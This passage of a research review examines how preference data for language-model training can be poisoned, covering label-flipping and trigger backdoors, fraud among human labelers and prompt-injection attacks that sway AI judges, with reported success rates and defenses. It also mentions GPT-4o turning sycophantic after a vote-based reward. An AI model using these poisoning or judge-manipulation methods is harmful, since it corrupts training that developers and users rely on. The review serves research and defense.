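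They also made a backdoor whose trigger was a common question word. Ordinary users' prompts already contain it, so the attacker only has to rank answers. The effect spread to prompts without the trigger. Answers were longer on 70 percent of prompts with the trigger and 54 percent of those without it.

As a defense, Wang and colleagues removed the 5 percent of training examples that the reward model fitted worst. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73 to 65 percent, but the share of harmful answers rose to 12 percent, so the defense made the model less safe. The attack is limited because the attacker needs access to the entire dataset to choose the best labels to flip, which a labeling company might have but an individual labeler would not.

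In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticize a particular company or group, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They added comparisons with answers written by a language model. The added comparisons amounted to 1 percent of a dataset based on Reddit votes and 4.6 percent of Anthropic's helpfulness data. They also put the planted answers into the supervised fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues treat adding comparisons as a separate type of attack from flipping labels, because the attacker also controls the text.

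The 11-billion-parameter policy learned through best-of-N training, in which it wrote 32 answers to each prompt and then trained on the one the reward model picked as best. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and data set. Success meant that the share of answers mentioning the name in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10 percent. The share reached 95 percent or more in 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, but criticism was harder to plant.

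In this experiment, reinforcement learning made the attack stronger. The result probably differs from Rando and Tramèr's because this attack had no trigger, so the policy could earn a reward for mentioning the name on any prompt. This also made the attack obvious, since anyone would notice a chatbot that brings up Coca Cola in nearly every answer. However, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not change.

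Baumgärtner and colleagues considered automatic detection ineffective because the planted answers closely resembled the ordinary ones. They thought it more promising to get the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources. To approximate this, they had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers. In the early rounds, it chose few answers that mentioned the name, but it chose them too once most of the answers mentioned it. They didn't retrain the policy on these choices, so they couldn't tell whether a clean reward model would have stopped the attack from getting stronger with each round.

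### Larger and later tests

The models in these three experiments are long out of date. Newer studies cover more models and training methods, but the models are still fairly small. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When they altered 3 percent of the comparisons to make the models mention a certain name in response to a trigger, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 to 82 percentage points.

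Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was more resistant than the smaller one. These results therefore make it hard to predict how a much larger commercial model would respond.

Two other groups tested backdoors using the same Anthropic harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) used DPO on three models with about 7 billion parameters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both PPO and DPO on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

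| Experiment | Training method | Data altered | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | 5% of comparisons | Backdoor appears |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | 4–5% of comparisons at random, or 0.5% carefully chosen | Similar levels of harm |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | 5% of comparisons | Almost no effect |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | 5% of comparisons and 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data | Backdoor in the larger models, none in the smallest |
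| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO, smallest model | 1.5% of comparisons | 92.8% harmful answers |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO, smallest model | 1% of comparisons and 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data | 100% harmful answers |

The PPO results seem to conflict. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned their fine-tuning data, but they report that the attack works without that step. In the 2026 experiment, the attack failed without it. One possible reason is that Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, so the policy would have produced few harmful answers for the poisoned reward model to reinforce.

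Sanderson and colleagues found that two attacks that look harmless separately can work together. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the fine-tuned model comply with over 90 percent of triggered harmful requests. Preference training on clean labels cut this to almost zero and appeared to remove the backdoor. But when they also flipped 5 percent of the preference labels, the backdoor survived in the larger models. A developer who tested each supplier's data with everything else clean would probably approve both. The fine-tuning data also matters for developers who replace their labelers with an AI judge, because they can still buy that data from outside.

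Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip only 212 labels to plant a strong backdoor, but they chose which ones using a model they had trained on the clean data, which an ordinary labeler couldn't do. The best labels to flip also depend on the model. The most useful examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, which shared 22 percent of theirs with each other. Without a trigger, the attack was much harder. Flipping a carefully chosen 25 percent of the labels had about as much effect as flipping 50 percent at random. RLHFPoison changed the model's general behavior by flipping only 5 percent of the labels, but it targeted response length, which the honest labels did not directly counteract.

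A model can also learn a false preference without acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), DPO training on data with 10 percent of the comparisons poisoned led two models to favor the planted answer in about 99 percent of the poisoned training pairs. But on new prompts with the trigger, one model produced the attacker's desired behavior only 30 percent of the time and the other 7 percent. This may be because DPO only compares two answers. If the probability of the planted answer falls from 2 percent to 1 percent while that of the rejected answer falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the model favors the planted answer ten to one but will still rarely write it.

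### Votes from ordinary users

The attackers in these experiments could edit the data or worked as labelers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, considered what an ordinary user could do with only a chat window and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The user can't write the model's answers, but can prompt it so that it sometimes gives a false answer, and then vote for that answer. If the developer trains on the votes, the resulting change in the model reaches everyone who uses it.

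The researchers simulated the votes and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They usually used 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The main training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from approvals and disapprovals of single responses and doesn't need pairs. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false answer 5 percent of the time before training and 51 or 65 percent afterward, depending on the version of the attack. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 81 percent. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

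The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It went back to its original answers about the animal and the news even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it gave false answers 16 percent of the time. The exception was computer code, where the standard 200 examples led the model to include a security flaw in 60 percent of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

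The paper describes the results with DPO as comparable, but the rates are much lower, with false answers to 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 5 percent of open ones. A developer that trains directly on preference pairs may therefore be less exposed than the main results suggest.

Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73 percent of the time. Rando and Tramèr had concluded that the share matters more, but from a different test, which compared a larger share with repeated training on the same examples. If Hillel and colleagues are right, a company can't rely on millions of honest votes to outweigh a few hundred false ones. A limit per account would help more, although OpenAI's old limit for InstructGPT, 200 prompts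 per user, would have allowed this attack, which used exactly 200.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) that an April update to GPT-4o had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI withdrew the update. Nobody was attacking the model, and the votes came from a very large number of people, so the episode doesn't show whether a few hundred votes could have a similar effect.

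### What the simulations leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers made or altered the false preferences themselves. They did not bribe labelers, and no supervisor monitored the labeling. Rando and Tramèr explicitly assume no checks for false labels, and Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have protections they can't evaluate. The experiments therefore measure the effects of false labels once they are in the training data. Reports of real fraud in the labeling workforce are better evidence of how often false labels get there.

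Even a simple check could stop some of these attacks. Suppose a company has 40 labelers who each do 2.5 percent of the work, and it has a colleague repeat 100 of each person's comparisons. Honest labelers agree about 73 percent of the time, as they did for InstructGPT. To poison 5 percent of the data, two labelers would have to flip every comparison they make. Their agreement with colleagues would then fall to about 27 percent, a drop the company would easily notice if it checked.

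To poison 0.5 percent of the data, one labeler would have to flip a fifth of their labels, and their agreement rate would fall to about 64 percent. In a group of 40, roughly one honest labeler would score that low by chance. Checking agreement rates would catch the attack that Rando and Tramèr needed for a full backdoor, but it could easily miss the one that corrupted their reward model.

### The same labels from an AI judge

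A training algorithm receives a comparison and a label but no information about who made the label, so the same false labels would do the same harm whether they came from a person or an AI judge. Fu and colleagues came closest to comparing the two directly. They poisoned both Anthropic's human-labeled data and UltraFeedback, which was scored by an AI judge. With the trigger present, the helpfulness score of Llama-2 7B fell by 37 points with the human-labeled data and 39 points with UltraFeedback. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so this isn't a controlled test, but the results give no sign that an AI judge's labels are safer.

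In practice, the labels would differ because many judges give a probability, and reversing a probability does less damage than reversing a firm choice. If the reward model currently gives answer A a 70 percent chance of winning, a false label that names B pushes the scores toward B with a strength of 0.7. Reversing a judge's label from 70 percent for A to 30 percent produces a push of only 0.4. Someone editing the file could still write in 100 percent for B.

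Someone who changes an AI judge's rules could probably also produce more false labels than a few human labelers could. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip at least a quarter of the labels to make a model more harmful without a trigger. One or two labelers among 40 could flip far fewer than that, but someone who changes a judge's rules could flip enough. If the judge scores the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning, the attacker also has the power that Rando and Tramèr's labeler lost at that stage, because the compromised judge can reward each new harmful answer as the policy writes it.

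## Reports from the labeling industry

How often false labels get into real training data depends on who does the labeling and how closely anyone supervises them. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists, leaked documents and statements by the companies involved. In these accounts, workers who cheat mostly do it for money, and very few seem to care what the model learns. Some work under another person's name, submit junk or have a chatbot do the job.

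### The trade in worker accounts

Labeling companies recruit worldwide and pay according to local wages, so an American or European account can earn much more than a Kenyan one for the same work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation, describes the resulting black market in accounts. Many of the accounts on offer are for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, which helped OpenAI find its InstructGPT labelers. Outlier asks each worker for identity documents and tax details, but once it has verified an account, the owner can sell it or let somebody abroad do the work and share the pay.

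The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members under a Spanish alias. One man wanted to use their Spanish identity to open an Outlier account, and said he got ten false accounts ready for work every day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier's system asked for a photo ID, so they didn't learn whether the application would have succeeded. Another man offered them an existing account for $70, which he said paid $35 an hour. They sent him the $70 and then another $30 he demanded, but gave up when he asked for $50 more, and they never got the account.

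The reporters then posed as an account owner who would give a worker 40 percent of the earnings. They spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the earnings, and he showed them the account. Another said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. People advertising their services have reasons to exaggerate, so these numbers are not very reliable.

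Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had struggled with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and had barred people in some countries from certain projects to reduce cheating.

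The leading companies ban the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards against it. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every worker must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said the company had started banning significantly more people.

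The market clearly exists, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of the accounts are real or what share of labels comes from them. Most buyers probably want higher wages, and the man with the Canadian account said people lose accounts for poor work, so buyers have some reason to label honestly.

Even so, account trading weakens any defense that depends on knowing who made each label, such as the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Under that method, someone with 40 accounts would have as many votes as the entire InstructGPT workforce. In a project with 10,000 equally busy workers, those accounts would supply only 0.4 percent of the labels, slightly less than the share that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. An attacker who bought accounts would also not need to bribe existing workers, any of whom might report the offer.

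### Weak checks inside labeling projects

A worker with a genuine account can still submit worthless labels. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal Scale AI documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a program to train Google's AI systems. The program was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 workers flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a GPT model.

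Former workers told Inc. that many of the spammers still got paid. A former manager said nobody verified the degrees customers asked for, and that Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly right, since a program can receive a lot of spam without much of it reaching the customer. The documents are more than two years old, and Google has since stopped working with Scale AI.

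The instructions for human labelers can also be exposed. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes another Business Insider investigation, which found 85 project documents that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Outsiders could edit some of the files, though it isn't clear whether these included the manuals. Changing a labeler's manual would be like changing an AI judge's rubric, but TechRepublic doesn't report that anyone did this.

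### Alleged fraud at Mercor

The startup Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to make training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. In April 2026, Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* reported that Mercor had fired the lead manager of its Anthropic account. Four people familiar with a staff meeting said that chief executive Brendan Foody announced there that an employee had embezzled company funds.

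According to several former employees, the manager had hired his own father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Two sources said that the scheme was discovered in late December 2025, after someone noticed that Mercor was paying contractors more than it billed Anthropic, and that Anthropic hadn't known about it.

Mercor's spokesperson confirmed that there had been fraudulent bonus payments but said the company had recovered the money and that customers had lost nothing. The manager and Anthropic declined to comment.

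Former employees gave a different version in Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*. One said that the project required very advanced computer science expertise, that the manager's father was the only such expert he knew, and that the father did most of the work. Mercor's payroll system couldn't pay people daily, so the manager often paid contractors through a payment app and recorded the amounts as special bonuses. The former employee called this an open secret among early staff. Mercor's spokesperson said the founders hadn't known about the practice.

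Neither version includes a false label. But if the father did do most of the project, one manager was able to give a large part of a customer's data to a single person he chose. A manager who wanted to influence a model could do the same with an accomplice. A mismatch between two sets of payments apparently exposed the fraud, but an outsider's bribe to a labeler wouldn't appear in the company's accounts.

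Forbes also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to pass identity checks and work for the company. The suspicion is unconfirmed but plausible, because similar fraud has happened elsewhere. Gerut (2026), in *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions*, reports that a federal judge sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for leading an operation that placed North Korean workers in technology jobs at more than 100 American companies. Those workers wanted salaries, which help fund the North Korean government. Workers with the same aim at a labeling company would have little reason to change what a model learns, although their government could later instruct them to do so.

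### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, attackers breached Mercor through its use of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP. The group first compromised a widely used security scanner, which gave it a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. It used them to publish two malicious versions of the library, which collected passwords, access keys and other credentials from the systems that installed them. These versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but developers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month.

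Nolan (2026) reported on April 2, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. By then, the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and had posted samples. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but hadn't paused its projects. People whose data may have leaked began to sue, and Gazetteer SF later counted at least seven class actions over the breach.

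On June 25, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation was complete. Its account of the damage is much milder than the claims The Next Web collected in April.

| What the attackers may have taken | Basis for the claim | Mercor's account in June |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 terabytes of data, including source code, a user database, recorded video interviews and identity documents | Hackers' claims and court filings | Gives no total |
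| Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people | Hackers' claims and court filings | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Customers' labeling protocols, criteria for choosing data, and training strategies | Press reports of a possible leak | "Very limited" effect on customer information |

The two accounts of the personal data may be compatible, because 40,000 people would be only 0.8 percent of five million. On customer information, Mercor said that many customers run their projects on their own platforms. It also said that all frontier labs had increased their work with Mercor over the previous few months. That presumably includes Meta, but Mercor didn't name any customers.

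These accounts all describe theft, and none reports that anyone altered labels. The theft could still help a later attack. Someone with a customer's labeling protocol would know what the labelers look for and could make false labels more believable, and stolen identity documents could help people pose as verified experts. Mercor said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the experts' data fraudulently.

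The breach at Mercor, which sells human work, began with software for connecting to AI models. Training that relies on an AI judge can depend on the same kind of software. A library such as LiteLLM can carry the rubric and the answers to the judge, then carry the judge's choice back. An attacker who controlled the library could read the rubric and might be able to change every returned choice without touching the judge's rules or weights. The attacker would have to do more to get the same control over human labels, because each worker decides separately, but could also edit the finished file of labels.

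There is no sign that the malicious versions of LiteLLM altered any model's replies, and a developer that runs its own judge on its own machines may not use such a library. Still, one compromised package reached thousands of companies within an hour, faster than any bribery scheme could spread.

### Labelers who use AI at work

OpenAI still pays people to evaluate ChatGPT's answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts, summarize what they think each user wants, and rate and criticize several possible answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

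A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several people doing such work had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to an internal document, these projects can have more than ten thousand contractors. One of the three said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "tons" of people had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked through Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

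The instructions to reviewers show how hard AI-generated work is to catch. They ban automatic AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, looking for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion, and must not reveal why they suspect someone. Scale AI's supervisors had earlier been advised to check work with a detector called ZeroGPT. Companies could monitor workers' computers more closely, but Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reports complaints about such monitoring from Scale AI's workforce.

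No developer or labeling company has published the share of its preference labels that workers made with AI. The closest measurements vary widely and come from crowdsourcing platforms, where people complete short paid tasks for researchers.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarize texts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30 percent for a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut that rate by about half. Workers were more tempted to use a chatbot on these tasks than on most, because chatbots are particularly good at summarizing.

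In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10 percent of free-text answers on Prolific and more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, which has a worse reputation for quality. They had no way to confirm these suspicions.

The best evidence so far suggests a much lower rate. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, rather than inferring AI use from typing patterns. They matched these histories to the workers' records of 712,930 tasks completed from December 2022 to February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT on 7,100 of these tasks, or 1 percent, and the rate didn't rise over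 the period.

About 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but most did so rarely. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64 percent of the assisted tasks, or about 217 each, while the rest averaged fewer than seven. The true rate for these workers may be higher than 1 percent, because about three quarters of them also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers didn't have those histories.

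About half of the AI-assisted tasks involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, as preference labeling does. A click leaves no writing style to examine, and Prolific's AI-use detector covers only written answers. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted tasks for payment, almost exactly the rate for unassisted work. They also approved all 60 tasks in which the workers' chats showed that the instructions prohibited AI.

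The 1 percent figure can't be applied directly to preference labeling. Companies like Mercor ban AI, employ reviewers and fire people, which should discourage its use. But labelers may do similar work for hours every day, and Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on tasks that paid better and took longer. The concentration of AI use among a few workers seems more likely to carry over. If one labeler in 40 let a chatbot make every choice, 2.5 percent of the labels would come from AI even if the other 39 never used it.

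### When a human label comes from a chatbot

A labeler who wants to save time can paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and click on its choice. The dataset then records an AI's judgment as a human preference, and the developer doesn't know which model made it or what instructions that model received. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* describes a similar case in which workers on a content moderation project used ChatGPT to classify material because they were under pressure and lacked adequate guidelines.

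Such a label isn't necessarily worse. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained equally good models on human and AI labels, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. But the developer may not have the second, independent source of judgment it believes it has.

Suppose a developer tests its AI judge against labels sold to it as human, and the judge actually agrees with people 75 percent of the time. If labelers secretly got 10 percent of the labels from the same model, and the model always makes the same choice when shown the same comparison, the measured agreement rises to 77.5 percent. At 30 percent, it rises to 82.5 percent. The judge would seem to match human preferences better because the test partly compares the judge with itself. Labels from a different chatbot would inflate the result less, by an amount that depends on how many mistakes the two models share.

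Having a second labeler repeat some comparisons does little to catch someone who copies a chatbot's choices, though it would easily expose someone who always chose the worse answer. The AI judge in Lee and colleagues' experiment agreed with people slightly more often than people agree with one another, although on easier pairs than average. A labeler who copied a good chatbot could therefore look better than an honest colleague, and two labelers who used the same chatbot would agree almost all the time.

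Hidden AI use also exposes human labeling to prompt injection, because a labeler who pastes an answer into a chatbot also pastes in any commands it contains. The labeler might not notice them, particularly if they didn't read the answer first. Anyone who can affect the text being compared, such as a user whose prompts end up in the labeling queue, could influence a label that the developer considers safe from this kind of attack. None of the reports on secret AI use describes such a case.

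### Sabotage and bribery

One contractor who had trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training and at other times chose at random. They wondered how much difference this made when hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

The sabotage probably made very little difference. If 300 people shared the work equally, one of them would supply a third of 1 percent of the labels, and without a trigger to set them apart, the false ones would conflict with everyone else's. The sabotage should also be fairly easy to detect by comparing the contractor's choices with a colleague's, since even the random ones would match only about half the time. The contractor apparently kept working, so either nobody was checking agreement or the sabotage was rarer than the account suggests. The source is anonymous, and Cox's article doesn't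 include the labels.

None of these reports describes a labeler who took a bribe to change preference labels. The closest cases are a manager accused of diverting money, people who rent out their identities, and a labeler who sabotaged models without being paid to.

The lack of public reports of bribery is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most cases would probably stay hidden. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a bribery scheme has occurred at a major developer. If the public would hear about such a scheme only 10 percent of the time, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 18 percent. If the public would hear about it 90 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent.

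The lower chance of discovery seems closer to the truth. A bribed labeler who flips a small share of their labels looks much like an honest one who often disagrees with colleagues. Tech Policy Press found that confidentiality agreements prevent many workers from discussing their projects, and the contractors who talked to Cox stayed anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. A company that discovered a bribe would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Anthropic reportedly didn't know about the alleged embezzlement on its own account at Mercor, even though that case left evidence in Mercor's bills.

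The reports suggest that an attacker who wants to influence human labels may find it easier to become a labeler than to bribe one. Verified accounts are for sale, at least some customers' instructions have been open to anyone with a link, and checks on workers have sometimes been loose.

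## Tests of AI judges and people with manipulated text

An attacker may be able to influence an AI judge without a worker's account or a bribe, because the judge reads text that outsiders can write, and the right text can change its verdict. Researchers have tested this kind of manipulation much more often than fraud among labelers, partly because the experiments are easy to run. Anyone with access to a model can ask it to compare two answers, alter one and ask again.

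### Why a judge can obey the text it evaluates

To have a model compare answers, the developer's program typically combines the rules, the user's question and the answers into a single text, with the answers under headings such as "Response A". The model predicts what should come next, and its prediction becomes the verdict. The headings help the model tell the parts apart, but a sentence in an answer can still affect the prediction in the same way as a sentence in the rules. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

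SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't separate the two. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) quotes the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that prompt injection may "never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

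An answer can also mislead a judge without giving it commands, for example by falsely claiming that somebody has already checked it. Most studies test answers with commands and answers without them together.

### The standard test

In the usual design, a judge first evaluates a set of unaltered answers. The researchers then change one answer in each case, normally by adding text that doesn't improve it, and ask the same judge again. The main result is the attack success rate:

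$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that changed in the attacker's favor}}{\text{attempts}}$$

In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) ran this test with controls on two small judges, each with 3 billion parameters, that compared pairs of answers from a public collection. Attack text that the researchers optimized against the judge's own output probabilities changed 31 to 32 percent of the verdicts. Shuffling the tokens of successful attack texts cut their success to about 3 percent. A plain request to choose the altered answer changed about 5 percent of the verdicts. Random text of the same length as the attack changed only 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so extra text alone had little effect.

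An outsider usually can't see those probabilities, so the 5 percent figure is probably closer to what an ordinary attacker would achieve against these two judges. The researchers also didn't test swapping the order of the two answers, which can affect a judge's choice even without an attack.

### RobustJudge

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger test called RobustJudge, with 15 attacks, 8 defenses and 13 models. Its eight tasks include translation, summarization, programming and mathematics. For each item, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and the researchers checked that it was poor. A reliable judge should give that answer a low score, or prefer the correct reference answer when it sees both.

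The most effective attack combined several simple techniques. On translation, it had a success rate of 94.6 percent when the judges scored single answers and 51.1 percent when they compared pairs. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Maloyan and colleagues, because RobustJudge defines success differently.

In the pairwise test, the attack counts as successful whenever the judge fails to choose the reference answer. This includes mistakes the judge would have made without the attack, so the success rate would be 50 percent against a judge that chose at random. In the single-answer test, the researchers take the change in the judge's score, subtract any change in an automatic measure of the answer's quality, and count the attack as successful if the result is positive. For example, an attack would count as successful if a translation got 3 out of 10 both before and after it,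 but the added text lowered the quality measure from 0.40 to 0.35.

The average size of the change is therefore more informative than the success rate. Seven attacks on GPT-5 had a combined success rate of 82.8 percent, but the average change was equivalent to only 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the success rate was 92.1 percent and the average change was 2.6 points. One simple attack moved its scores by the equivalent of 8.6 points. Neither reasoning models nor models trained specifically as judges were consistently safer.

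The wording of the judge's instructions strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. Li, Xu and colleagues tried three widely used templates on the pairwise translation task. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed to choose the reference answer 38 percent of the time with the simplest template and 96 percent of the time with a more detailed one called Arena-Hard. But Arena-Hard was the safest of the three for Llama-3.1-8B, with an average failure rate of about 1 percent across three attacks.

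The researchers then searched for a better template and found one that tells the judge to write its own answer before evaluating the others. It cut Mistral-7B's failure rate from 96 percent to 14 percent. But OpenChat, the judge they had used in the search, failed more often with the new template than with Arena-Hard, averaging 6 percent instead of 2 percent. A template that works well with one judge may therefore not be safe with another.

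They also tested a commercial service, Alibaba's PAI-Judge. The standard attacks hardly changed its scores. An automated search combined with long, irrelevant padding had a larger effect. The overall score of one flawed answer varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the padding. On a second version of the service, some lengths pushed it down to about 1. This was a single example, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

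### What the defenses cost

RobustJudge also measured how each defense affects honest answers. The figures below come from the translation task, where attacks succeeded about 60 percent of the time without a defense. The third column gives the share of honest answers that the filters let through or, for the other defenses, how well they preserved the judge's normal scores.

| Defense | Attack success | Honest judging preserved | Extra computation |
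|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 17% | 30% | None |
| Rejecting answers with improbable passages | 22% | 40% | Several passes of a scoring model |
| Rejecting answers that are improbable overall | 28% | 43% | Two passes of a scoring model |
| Asking a language model whether the answer is an attack | 27% | 67% | One model call per answer |
| Marking off the answer, repeating the instructions or adding a warning | 61–64% | 92–93% | None |

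The simple changes to the prompt did not help here, and the defenses that worked also disrupted much of the honest judging. Li, Xu and colleagues consider the language model detector the best compromise, but it rejected a third of the honest answers. If a developer discarded every comparison in which the detector rejected either answer, and the rejections were independent, only 0.67², or about 45 percent, of the honest comparisons would remain.

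A developer might accept that loss, since AI labels are cheap. The bigger problem is that filtering could remove most of the data for some languages and hardly any for others, because the detector's acceptance rate varied widely between language pairs. The attackers in this test also didn't adapt to the defenses, whereas a determined attacker would.

Developers can also train the judge on examples of the trick. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and others in which leading models accepted some nearly empty answers as correct up to 80 to 90 percent of the time. A judge trained on similar answers labeled as wrong accepted almost none of them. This result is better than any in the table, but it concerns one narrow kind of attack that the developer already knew about.

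### Attacks through the answer and through the instructions

The attackers in RobustJudge can change only the answer they submit. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) compared such attackers with ones who have access to the judge's instructions. They tested four attacks on five judges across four tasks, and counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed which of two answers the judge chose.

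| Attack | Through the judged text | Through the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 42.3% | 58.7% |
| Unusual vocabulary followed by a command | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Command disguised by relevant-looking text | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Text improved by automated search | 53.2% | 68.5% |

Access to the instructions raised the success rate by 11 to 16 percentage points. This advantage is smaller than one might expect, probably because these attackers still relied on trick text to confuse the judge. Someone who can edit a judge's rules can simply write a different rule instead.

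The older commercial models in the test, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were harder to manipulate than the small open ones. A direct command succeeded about 31 percent of the time against them, compared with 61 percent against the open models. Three filters used together still missed between 19 and 42 percent of the attacks.

The kind of task also mattered. Direct commands worked 63 percent of the time when judges predicted human preferences but 39 percent of the time when they reviewed code. In RobustJudge, judges under attack made more errors on summaries than on mathematics or logic. This is unfortunate for preference training, because developers depend on judges most for work that a program can't check, and programs can often check the tasks on which judges resist manipulation best.

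Some of the attacks came from a public contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Contestants wrote short essays meant to make several AI judges disagree about the score. Maloyan and Namiot report that nearly all the effective entries contained direct commands to give a particular score.

### What researchers have and haven't tested

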